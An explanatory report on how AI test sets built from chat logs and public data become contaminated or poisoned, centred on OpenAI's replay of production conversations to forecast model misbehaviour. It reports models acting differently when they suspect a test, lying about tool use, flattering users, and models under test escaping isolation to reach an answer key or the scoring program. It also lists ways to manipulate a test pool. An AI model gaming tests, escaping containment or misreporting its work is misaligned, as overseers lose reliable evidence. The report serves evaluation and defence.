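# Contamination and poisoning of AI test sets built from usage data

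## Test sets drawn from usage and public data, and how they gate a release

A test set is a collection of tasks, or items, that a developer gives to an AI model to measure how well or how safely it performs. An item can be a question with a known answer, a faulty program with checks that a repair must pass, or a conversation that stops just before the assistant's next reply. The developer runs the model on every item, scores each output and averages the scores. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these averages to compare models and to help decide whether to release a new one.

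Many test items now come from people's conversations with an earlier model, their votes on its answers, and public exams and code on the web. This material makes a test more realistic, but it also gives people outside the test a way to affect the result. The model may already have been trained on the items, or someone may have influenced the material they came from.

### A score is an estimate

A developer who tests a model on 5,000 questions wants to know about all the other questions that people might ask it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, puts this in statistical form: suppose that someone drew the questions at random from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The average score on the test, $\bar{s}$, is then an estimate of the average over that population. For $n$ independent items that a model gets either right or wrong, the typical error of the estimate (its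 standard error) is

$$SE = \sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$$

For a model that scores 80%, the standard error is about 3.1 percentage points on HumanEval, a coding test of 164 problems, and about 0.6 points on MATH, which has 5,000. The usual 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the score. Developers often leave it out, and *evalci* (2026), a paper that introduces software for such calculations, criticizes the literature for still treating scores as exact measurements.

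The formula assumes that items are independent, but real items often come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the grouping and 0.44 when ignoring it. Conversations also come in groups, because one person writes many of them. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage delusional thinking, contains 677 conversation histories from only 18 people, so it provides much less information about users in general than histories from 677 different people would.

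A standard error, grouped or not, measures only the uncertainty from random sampling. If the model has memorised the answers, or if one person's script produced half the conversations, the average is wrong but the formula gives the same small standard error.

### Where the items come from

A pool is all the material from which a developer samples test items. The pool for a usage-drawn test set is what real users sent to a deployed system, and the richest such pool is the developer's own production logs. OpenAI replays old conversations with a new model to forecast its behaviour. For this work, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their pool excluded conversations from employees, enterprise customers, software that calls the model directly,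 and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. It also excluded temporary chats and any conversation with a file attached.

Developers can also use logs to build a much more selective test. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues at Meta (2026) used 4,832 fixed examples to predict which versions of an assistant would bring users back. Their method for choosing examples starts with a broad random pool and removes duplicates and one-turn exchanges. A language model then picks the turn at which a weak and a strong assistant would most plausibly respond differently. OpenAI keeps a set of "Production Benchmarks", built from real conversations that its existing models handled badly, and another set of conversations in which users flagged a factual error.

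Researchers outside the companies rarely see production logs, so they rely on public collections. WildChat's makers collected its conversations in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT in exchange for explicit consent to publish the anonymised chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds about a million conversations that visitors to a public demonstration and comparison site had with roughly two dozen models. *DelusionEval* draws on a corpus of 391,562 messages from real users' chats, and eight team members read candidate passages to confirm that each showed the behaviour they were looking for.

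Comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena supply judgements as well as prompts. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then ranks the models by these votes. Developers collect simpler votes through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in their own products.

Public material is an older source of test items than usage data, and it is still common. AIME, an American mathematics competition, is also used to test AI models. SWE-bench takes its items from GitHub, the code-hosting site, where users report faults in a program ("issues") and its maintainers publish the repairs. These items don't come from chatbot usage, but they show the first of the two weaknesses. Developers train their models on text from the web, where the questions and often the answers appear. In their survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against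 Data Contamination*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) regard some overlap as unavoidable for published tests, and note that outsiders can seldom measure it because many companies keep their training data secret.

### Why developers turned to usage data

In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI gave three reasons for testing models on real conversations. The first is coverage. People who write test questions by hand test for failures they have already thought of, whereas a large sample of real conversations includes situations nobody planned for.

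The second is selection. Difficult prompts show how a model behaves in hard cases but give little idea of how often it will fail in ordinary use. To estimate that, a developer needs the prevalence of a behaviour, meaning how often it occurs in a defined body of traffic, usually per 100,000 assistant turns. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied that model, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. Because this rate is so low, nine extra violations in a sample of 100,000 turns would double it, and Miller's formula gives a standard error of about 2.9 per 100,000, a third of the estimate.

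The third reason is that models can often tell a test from real use, and may behave better when they do. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into real traffic and tests. It classed 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, mostly because of obvious cues such as exam-style wording. It also classed 5.38% of real conversations and a similar 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests.

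That advantage may not last. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. In 9.6% of them, the model's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76%, but several different models had produced that traffic, so some of the gap may reflect Astra rather than the replay. Still, realistic prompts alone evidently did not keep the model from suspecting a test.

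Random samples of usage data can miss rare but disastrous failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a random sample of a million. Developers therefore keep hand-picked hard cases alongside the samples of ordinary traffic.

### What a release gate is

A release gate is a decision rule or review in which test results count for or against releasing a model. Some gates are hard thresholds that stop the launch if the model fails. In others, people weigh the result alongside other evidence. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), for example, OpenAI described some safety evaluations as "blocking" and said it had used others, on hallucination and deception, more to track progress than to stop a launch.

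The GPT-5.6 release went through the softer kind of gate, which leaves room for judgment. OpenAI replayed production conversations and predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, one of two statistically significant changes. It judged that the model still met its safety bar and that the rise did not materially change the model's overall risk. A rule that no category may get significantly worse would have blocked the release.

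Test results can decide a release even when they are only meant to inform a judgement. In April 2025 OpenAI was about to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update did well in offline tests and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version, but some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it on the basis of the test results. Three days after completing the rollout, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI's A/B tests also measured those ratings, so the model was tested partly on the approval it had been trained to win.

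At Meta, the suite drawn from usage gates a release less directly. Li and colleagues use it to choose which candidates to test in a randomised experiment on real users, and that experiment remains the evidence for launch. An error in the suite could still matter, since a candidate that ranks too low may never reach the experiment.

Tests do sometimes stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting honestly on its work.

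### One item, from user to decision

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to help with an angry message to a neighbour. If she has allowed the developer to use her data and the conversation passes the other filters, her request enters the pool.

The developer then draws a sample from the pool. In a simple random sample, every item is equally likely to be chosen, so a person's chance of being selected depends on what counts as an item. Williams and colleagues sampled user turns, so a person who sends 200 eligible messages has 200 times the chance of a person who sends one. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI sampled conversations, so 200 messages in one long conversation count once.

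If the developer samples her request, it keeps the conversation up to that point and discards the old model's reply. Labelling then adds what is needed for scoring, such as an answer key for an exam question or a vote on a comparison site. Here, a written policy on harassment is enough. The new model writes a reply, and a grader, usually another language model with fixed instructions, marks whether it violates the policy. The developer uses these marks to calculate the rate of violations per 100,000 turns, which goes to the people who decide on the release.

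The developer, the users, outsiders who never use the product, and the model itself can all interfere during this process. The table lists the ways each could do so, whether or not anyone has used them.

| Step | Who can interfere | How |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Users, outsiders | Run scripted accounts or campaigns; plant text online that users paste into chats |
| Pool | Developer, users | Set eligibility rules that leave out awkward traffic; opt out in large numbers |
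| Sampling | Developer | Choose a convenient month; drop or redraw items |
| Labelling | Users, developer | Cast false votes; write a lenient policy or answer key |
| Model run | Developer, outsiders, model | Train on the items; publish the answers; look the answers up during the test |
| Score | Developer, model | Report only the best of several runs; exploit a flaw in the grader |
| Decision | Developer | Move the threshold; explain a bad result away |

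The model belongs on this list because of a real incident as well as theory. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment and attacked another company's systems. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato note in *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) that the published accounts disagree on whether the attack reached an answer key or targeted the scoring program.

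### Contamination and poisoning

Contamination means that a model gets information relevant to a test item's answer by some means other than the ability being tested. The model may get this information during training or find it while the test is running (run-time acquisition).

Poisoning a pool means adding or altering material in the pool, or its labels, to change the test results. This can happen even if the model has learned nothing it should not have, because the tampering is in the questions or the labels.

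Contamination can happen without anyone intending it, while poisoning is always deliberate. Angulo and colleagues divide contamination into five types and compare it to two students who get the same mark, one of whom had seen the answer key. They don't count it as contamination when a model tricks the grader into accepting a bad answer, because the model has learned nothing about the answer. This isn't poisoning of the pool either, as long as the items and labels are unchanged.

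Machine-learning researchers usually use "data poisoning" to mean an attack on training data, but in this report it means an attack on test data. In robust statistics, the study of methods that tolerate bad data, "contamination" means that a share $\varepsilon$ of the observations comes from the wrong source, so the data follow $(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$ instead of the distribution of interest, $P$. If $Q$ is traffic that an attacker sent to change a score, a statistician would still call this contamination, but the following sections call it poisoning.

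## Replaying production conversations before a release

Deployment simulation, the replay method introduced in the previous section, is probably the fullest public example of a test set built from usage data and used to inform releases. OpenAI published it in June 2026. Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll had described a predecessor, "production evaluations", in December 2025. Williams and colleagues reused its categories of misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developer did not intend) in deployment simulation, with slight changes.

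According to OpenAI, the results have already helped it find blind spots in its older tests and make deployment decisions.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, Y, and keeps each conversation up to that point (the prefix).
2. The candidate model, X, writes the next reply in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
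3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grading instructions for each category and calculates how often X's replies fall into it.
5. If OpenAI releases X, it grades real conversations with X in the same way and compares the results with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues use $r_c(X \to Y)$, the rate of category $c$ when model X answers prefixes from model Y's conversations, to forecast $r_c(X)$, the rate once people use X. Only the final reply comes from X, so the replay can't show how a conversation would have developed if X had answered from the start. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

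The study covered about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, graphic violence and encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine concern honesty, such as inventing the output of a tool or claiming to be working in the background. GPT-5 graded both the simulated and the real replies. If it consistently missed some kind of harassment, the forecast rate and the rate measured later would both be too low, so the forecast would still look accurate.

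### How well the forecasts did

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. These cover only nine of the harmful-content categories. The other used the old model's rate of misbehavior as the prediction for the new model.

For a release decision, the simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues show that where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the six misses for the Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where the old and new models both scored zero, so the prompts indicated no direction. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction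 of 84% of these larger changes.

Nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change that much. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the Challenging Prompts 16 times. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the Challenging Prompts 9 times, little better than chance. Mistakes about small changes usually matter less, but the simulation also missed one large change. Disallowed sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 turns between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, although both methods had predicted a fall.

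The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, which for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. Across 60 pairs of category and model, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so a method can achieve a high correlation just by getting their rough order right.

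The forecasts for GPT-5.4 included some clear successes and some bad misses. All rates in this table are per 100,000 assistant turns.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
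| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |

To compare the methods, Williams and colleagues penalised each forecast according to how improbable it made the real result. If $K$ of $N$ replies fall into a category and the forecast rate was $p$, the penalty is

$$-\left[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

On this measure, the simulation beat the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The study therefore does not support the claim that simulation forecasts rates better than assuming no change. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which made that assumption hard to beat. The simulation came closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the other 9.

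The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low, implying that the behaviour would almost disappear, but it tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

The audit for unknown misbehaviour has had only one real test, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues ran the audit retrospectively and concluded that it would have found the behaviour before release. For GPT-5.4, they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in real traffic and found none. They take this as evidence that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of turns, assuming that their audit catches any behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample.

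For rarer failures, they suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the bias.

### Forecasts revised after the release

OpenAI preregistered the GPT-5.4 study, filing the first version of its forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the release. The researchers then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the real misbehaviour rates until the next day, so the team couldn't have fitted the new forecasts to them. But these forecasts came too late to inform the release decision.

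After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes. One was in the calculation that turned Challenging Prompts scores into forecast rates, and correcting it made that rival method stronger. The team had also miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rate look like a worse predictor than it was.

The table gives the p-value for each version, which is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the simulation had no real advantage. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

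| Version of the analysis | Against the previous model's rate | Against the Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, outcomes seen | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts that existed before the release passed neither test. The revised forecasts at first clearly beat the Challenging Prompts, but the advantage became borderline after corrections, and Williams and colleagues say readers should not treat the final result as confirmatory. They deserve some credit for publishing corrections that weakened their case. Still, the best evidence for the method comes from forecasts that the team improved after the release or made retrospectively for older models.

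### Where the errors come from

A forecast can fail because the test environment differs from the real product, or because people ask the new model different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes once GPT-5.4 was in use. They had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own conversations and compared the results with its real replies. The requests were the same, so any difference had to come from the environment. To measure the effect of a change in requests, they compared GPT-5.4's replies to these prefixes with its replies to older prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations.

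The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it. Errors from the two causes can cancel out, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation was realistic.

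The age of the conversations also seems to matter. For a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next. OpenAI was also changing its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) at the time, so the cause isn't clear. Williams and colleagues nevertheless suggest using the most recent traffic, which should make the forecast more current. However, a burst of unusual messages would make up a larger share of a two-week sample than of a two-month one.

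A realistic environment is hardest to build when a model can use tools to read files, run commands and contact other systems. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model do this on live systems as a test, so for its coding agent, Codex, it used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues gave this second model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated transcript and asked it to pick the real one. GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated transcript for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked these resources. Guessing would give 50%.

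OpenAI later used the same approach for GPT-6 Astra, replaying the 54,218 staff coding tasks mentioned in the previous section. It found 34 cases of serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation was somewhat less convincing than before, fooling the judge in 42.6% of comparisons. Astra also suspected a test more often than Sol, which might have made it behave better. But after OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model's written reasoning showed such suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases than Sol. This check isn't conclusive, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about its internal use.

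In ordinary chat, the simulation looks much more like real use. GPT-5.2 classed real and replayed conversations as tests about equally often. Williams and colleagues also measured "metagaming", which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario. It appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in between 0.84% and 76% of items in traditional tests. On all three of their measures of test awareness, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones. Some real conversations look like tests because people are trying out the chatbot's abilities or giving it their homework.

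### Public conversations as a substitute

Williams and colleagues also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection described earlier. The average error in the forecast rates was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

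Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested five OpenAI models by replaying chats from WildChat. The results were decent for chats that were two or three years old, and they even revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one. The forecasts were much worse for six categories that mostly concern work with tools, where the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat contains few such conversations. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

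Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. They checked the ranking against published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations. For the 11 models in both sets, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs the same way. An OpenAI model judged the WildChat replies, which could have favoured OpenAI, although the ranking hardly changed with a different OpenAI model as judge. Sheahan and Carroll aren't sure why the methods agree so well when Petri targets much more serious misbehaviour. Both may be measuring general quality. The comparison is useful as a check on manipulation, because users can't add anything to Petri's artificial conversations.

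Collection for WildChat ended in May 2024, so nobody can now add conversations to the sample, although anyone who used the free service during collection could have done so. The dataset is public, so any developer can train on it. OpenAI's private logs are harder for others to train on, but users add to them every day.

### Who can write to the pool

The main study's pool leaves out Codex as well as everything the previous section listed as excluded. Williams and colleagues say they excluded attachments because of technical limits, and they don't present any of the exclusions as a defence against manipulation.

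The exclusions still affect who could manipulate the test. Leaving out software that calls the model directly removes the easiest way to send automated messages in bulk, so an attacker would have to use ordinary ChatGPT accounts. But leaving out OpenAI's own employees and Enterprise customers, which are organisations OpenAI can identify and hold to a contract, means that members of the public supply a larger share of the pool.

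Users can also keep their conversations out of the pool. If people with a particular kind of request start using Temporary Chats or opt out of data use, that request becomes rarer in the test even if it stays just as common in the product. Williams and colleagues mention changes in privacy rules as one reason past traffic may stop matching future traffic.

The prefix of an eligible conversation contains the older model's replies as well as the user's messages. If that model searched the web, its replies may reflect text from third-party websites. Someone who never uses ChatGPT could therefore influence a test item, though they wouldn't know whether OpenAI would sample it.

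The check after release can't reveal problems in the excluded traffic, because OpenAI applies the same filters to the forecast and to the real conversations used to check it. A model could misbehave often when people upload documents, and the forecast would still look accurate. Williams and colleagues therefore say their rates best represent the filtered traffic.

They ran no experiment in which someone deliberately added conversations to change a forecast. The changes in traffic they discuss come from new products, world events, the seasons and similar causes.

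The check after release would offer some protection. If someone flooded ChatGPT with requests that the new model handles well, to make it look safer, and stopped once OpenAI released it, the real rate of misbehaviour would turn out higher than the forecast. OpenAI would notice the gap, but only after the release. If the flood continued, it would lower both the forecast and the real rate, and the forecast would look accurate. A small manipulation would be hard to spot in either case, because forecasts that are wrong by a factor of 1.5 are normal for this method. If someone tried to make a model look dangerous instead, staff might ignore the false alarm, because OpenAI says that the simulation's known errors raise doubts about whether a large predicted increase is real. Those doubts might also lead staff to ignore a real increase.

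OpenAI also searches real conversations for failures after release, and users can influence this search through their reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using language models to find conversations in which the user's mood gets worse and then assess whether ChatGPT was to blame. Such conversations are about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's rules for its models. A group of users who pretended to be upset could direct attention to replies they disliked. However, pretending would not be enough to turn a good answer into a recorded failure, because the language models still assess the reply itself.

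### The same conversations may train the model

The users in the pool have agreed to let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, which can include training on them. OpenAI could therefore train and later test a new model on the same conversation. Williams and colleagues explain how they removed names and account details, but neither they nor OpenAI, in its announcement, describe any step that keeps the sampled conversations out of training. OpenAI may well take such a step, but outsiders can't tell from what it has published.

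OpenAI might have trained the new model to give a better reply to the same request that the test repeats. Unlike a leaked exam, these conversations have no answer key to memorise, but such training would still make the model behave better in the simulation than with new requests, and the forecast would be too low. For GPT-5.4, 12 of the 20 forecasts were too low, 7 were too high and one was exactly right. This pattern is consistent with contamination but doesn't prove it, since an unrealistic environment could produce the same result.

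Comparing old and new prefixes gives better evidence. GPT-5.4 could not have trained on conversations that people started after its release, yet the simulation produced large errors on those too, so overlap with training data can't explain the worst errors. If overlap had any effect, it would have made GPT-5.4 behave better on the older prefixes than on the new ones. The two differed by at most about 2.5-fold, and changes in what people asked may explain some or all of that. Overlap could have had a larger effect only if some other change had hidden it.

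Conversations can also influence a new model without entering its training data. In its work on metagaming, OpenAI notes that developers turn misbehaviour they catch in deployment into new tests and then work to improve the scores. A later model may do well on those tests partly because its developers kept adjusting it until it did. This is more likely to affect the Challenging Prompts than a random sample of recent traffic, because the prompts are known failures and developers haven't worked on most of the conversations in a fresh sample.

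## What counts as contamination, and how much it raises scores

Researchers disagree about what counts as contamination. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) describes narrow definitions that cover only test data in pretraining, a model's first and largest round of training. Broader definitions include later training and even what a model takes in from users after release. Some researchers count an overlap between training and test data as contamination only if it improves the score. If a developer trains and tests a model on the same conversations, the harm depends on what the test is meant to measure.

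Angulo and colleagues instead define contamination in terms of the ability a developer claims to have measured. Seeing a question before the test counts as contamination only if it lets the model score well without using that ability.

### Five routes to the answer

The taxonomy has five types of contamination. Four involve information from training and differ in what that information is about: the test item, the material behind it, a later event that settled the answer, or the general pattern of such items. In the fifth, the model finds the information during the test.

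| Type | Example | Safeguard that fails | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The training data include a web page with the test's questions and answers | Filters that match exact words, if the page rewords the questions | Keeping the test private |
| Derivative | The test is private, but its authors wrote it from published medical case reports | Keeping the test private | Tracing the source material; asking questions that combine several sources |
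| Temporal | A test asks the model to predict which gene causes a disease, but the training data include the later discovery | Checking the sources, which all predate the discovery | Asking about things nobody knew when the training data ended |
| Distributional | A new word problem follows a template that is common in the training data | Writing new questions after the training data ended | Changing names and numbers and comparing the scores |
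| Acquired | The model searches the web during the test and finds the answers | Every precaution about training data | Isolating the test and reviewing what the model did |

Keeping a test set private prevents only direct contamination, because it hides the questions but not related information. The case reports are still on the web, journals spread news of the gene, and the template appears in thousands of other problems. Even a private coding task may come with a version history that contains the fix.

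Angulo and colleagues count a case as direct if keeping the test private would have prevented the exposure. A translated or reworded question therefore counts as direct, although many filters miss it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes checking all the training data for runs of words that match any of 208 tests, and acknowledges that this won't find paraphrases or translations. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on another open family, describes a check that also compares meanings and has a language model judge the closest matches.

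Distributional contamination is harder to identify because people also learn by practising similar problems. Angulo and colleagues suggest choosing in advance changes that don't affect the answer, such as new names or an irrelevant extra clause, and reporting scores with and without them. A gap too large to be chance suggests, but does not prove, that the model relies on the familiar pattern.

Acquired contamination affects a single run of a test, so the same questions can be useless for testing a model that can look them up online even if they are a fair test for a model without web access.

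The types are easier to define than to apply. Angulo and colleagues asked two outsiders to judge independently how published evaluations dealt with each type. For acquired contamination, the two agreed less often than the study's preset threshold required. Even after a clarification, 18 disagreements remained, 10 of them about whether the type applied at all.

### Style and grader exploits

A developer can also raise a score without giving the model any information about the answers, by tuning it towards the test's style. For example, a model that has practised multiple-choice exams learns to pick one letter and stop, which can make it look better than an equally able model that hasn't. Cheng and colleagues cite research that treats prior understanding of a task as separate from contamination.

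The line between learning a test's style and distributional contamination is blurry. Putting the final answer in a box is style, but a model may also learn that a certain kind of word problem always requires dividing the first number by the second. That gives it part of the solution, and the shortcut fails once someone changes the problem's structure.

Angulo and colleagues don't count exploiting the grader as contamination, and this distinction is easier to draw. A model contaminates its test run if it reads the answer key, but rewriting the scoring program to accept any answer is grader exploitation. Isolation helps against contamination, and a better scorer helps against grader exploitation. The distinction matters even when both happen together, as they did in the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models.

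### When the test comes from the logs

A logged conversation usually has no answer key, so the "answer" that can leak is any reply that the grader would accept.

Suppose a developer trains a new model on March's conversations, with improved replies, and draws its test from the same month. The contamination is direct, because the model has been trained on the requests in the test and the developer could have prevented this by holding them out. Drawing the test from April removes most of the overlap. Some remains, because a user may continue a March conversation in April, and the training data would contain its opening. The developer could also exclude everyone whose March conversations it used, but that would leave mostly new or occasional users, who may ask for different things.

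Published test questions also get into the logs when people paste them into chatbots. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate by Balloccu and colleagues that researchers testing closed models through their web interfaces exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. A developer that trains on these chats also trains on the test questions in them, even if it has filtered those questions out of its web text.

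*Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of an open model, reports that the model's developers removed 5.4% of the GPT-4 conversations in WildChat because they overlapped with the project's safety tests. The figure doesn't show how the overlap arose. Users may have pasted in test prompts, test makers may have borrowed from users, or both may have taken well-known prompts from the web.

Training on exam questions that users have pasted directly contaminates a published exam, because the exam's score should reflect performance on unseen problems. In a test set drawn from usage, pasted exam questions are part of what users normally send. If the model answers one from memory, the score correctly describes the service users get but overstates the model's mathematical ability.

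### Prompts that keep coming back

Common prompts cause the same problem on a larger scale. People ask for cover letters, holiday plans and help with the same homework month after month. If a model is trained on last month's conversations and tested on this month's, many of the test requests will resemble ones in its training data, even if the two sets have no conversations in common.

Let $q$ be the share of traffic made up of familiar prompts, $a$ the model's success rate on them and $b$ its success rate on everything else. Its overall success rate is

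$$S = qa + (1-q)b$$

Suppose that 30% of prompts are familiar, and that the model handles 95% of those well and 75% of the rest. Its overall rate is 81%. That is the right figure for a developer who wants to know how often users will get a good reply next month, provided those users keep asking the same things. Removing the familiar prompts would lower the score to 75% and understate how well the product works. On this view, handling common requests well is the ability the developer claims, and training on them is a legitimate way to acquire it.

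Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, raise a general form of this argument as an objection to their own work. Developers may no longer aim only for models that can handle unfamiliar problems, and may instead try to cover every common task in training. Spiesberger and colleagues accept the point but reply that developers should disclose when they do this. They add that even perfect coverage of familiar cases may not mean a model can handle new ones.

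Several practical reasons support taking that reply seriously. The mix of prompts can change, and if familiar prompts fell to 10% of traffic, the model in the example would succeed 77% of the time. A model with new tools may attract requests that nobody sent before, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their forecasts will hold after such jumps in capability. Users also phrase the same request in different ways, so a model that has memorised a response to one wording may fail on another. For a safety decision, $b$ may matter more than $S$, because a developer is more likely to have found and fixed failures on prompts that thousands of people send.

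If the test comes from the same month as the training data, the model has also been trained on one-off requests that will never return. In the example, its score could approach 95%, which would not reflect its performance in any future month.

Recurring prompts belong in a test that forecasts ordinary use, as long as the developer draws the test from traffic later than the training data. However, the test's score is misleading as evidence of general ability or of safety in new situations. Scoring familiar and unfamiliar prompts separately would provide a figure for each purpose, although the developer would have to decide how similar two prompts must be to count as the same.

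### Adding copies of a test on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of contamination by training one model on data that includes test items and comparing it with a model trained without them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, did this with MATH, the set of 5,000 competition problems mentioned earlier. They trained models of five sizes from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test, with worked solutions, into the training text.

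With up to ten copies, scores stayed close to those of the clean models. They rose sharply at around 100 copies, and with the most copies the models got almost everything right. But 100 copies is a lot. The test contains about 1.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), so 100 copies made up about 2% of the roughly 6.9 billion tokens the largest model trained on.

The gains came from recitation. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the largest model solved at most 0.04% of them, however many copies of the originals were in its training data. A chatbot that had memorised its replies to common prompts would likewise fail when users rephrased those prompts. But the clean model also scored close to zero. Models this small can hardly do competition mathematics, so the experiment can't show what a more capable model would learn from the same exposure.

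Random sampling also disrupts recitation. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of up to 40 for models trained on 1,000 copies, but by a factor of about 2 for models trained on ten or fewer.

Longer solutions give the model more chances to go wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the model's average "loss" at token $t$ of a solution, a measure of how unlikely it considered the correct token, usually followed

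$$\mathcal{L}_t \approx E + A\,t^{-\alpha}$$

The first term, $E$, is an error that never goes away, while the second shrinks as the model gets further into a familiar solution. The probability of reciting all $T$ tokens is roughly $\exp(-\sum_t \mathcal{L}_t)$. With little contamination, $E$ is above zero and the probability falls exponentially with length. With more contamination, $E$ is close to zero, but the probability still approaches zero as length grows if $\alpha$ is 1 or less. If $\alpha$ exceeds 1, the probability levels off above zero, and the model can recite even very long solutions. A temperature of $\tau$ changes $\alpha$ to about $\alpha/\tau$, so a higher temperature can prevent a recitation that succeeds at a low one.

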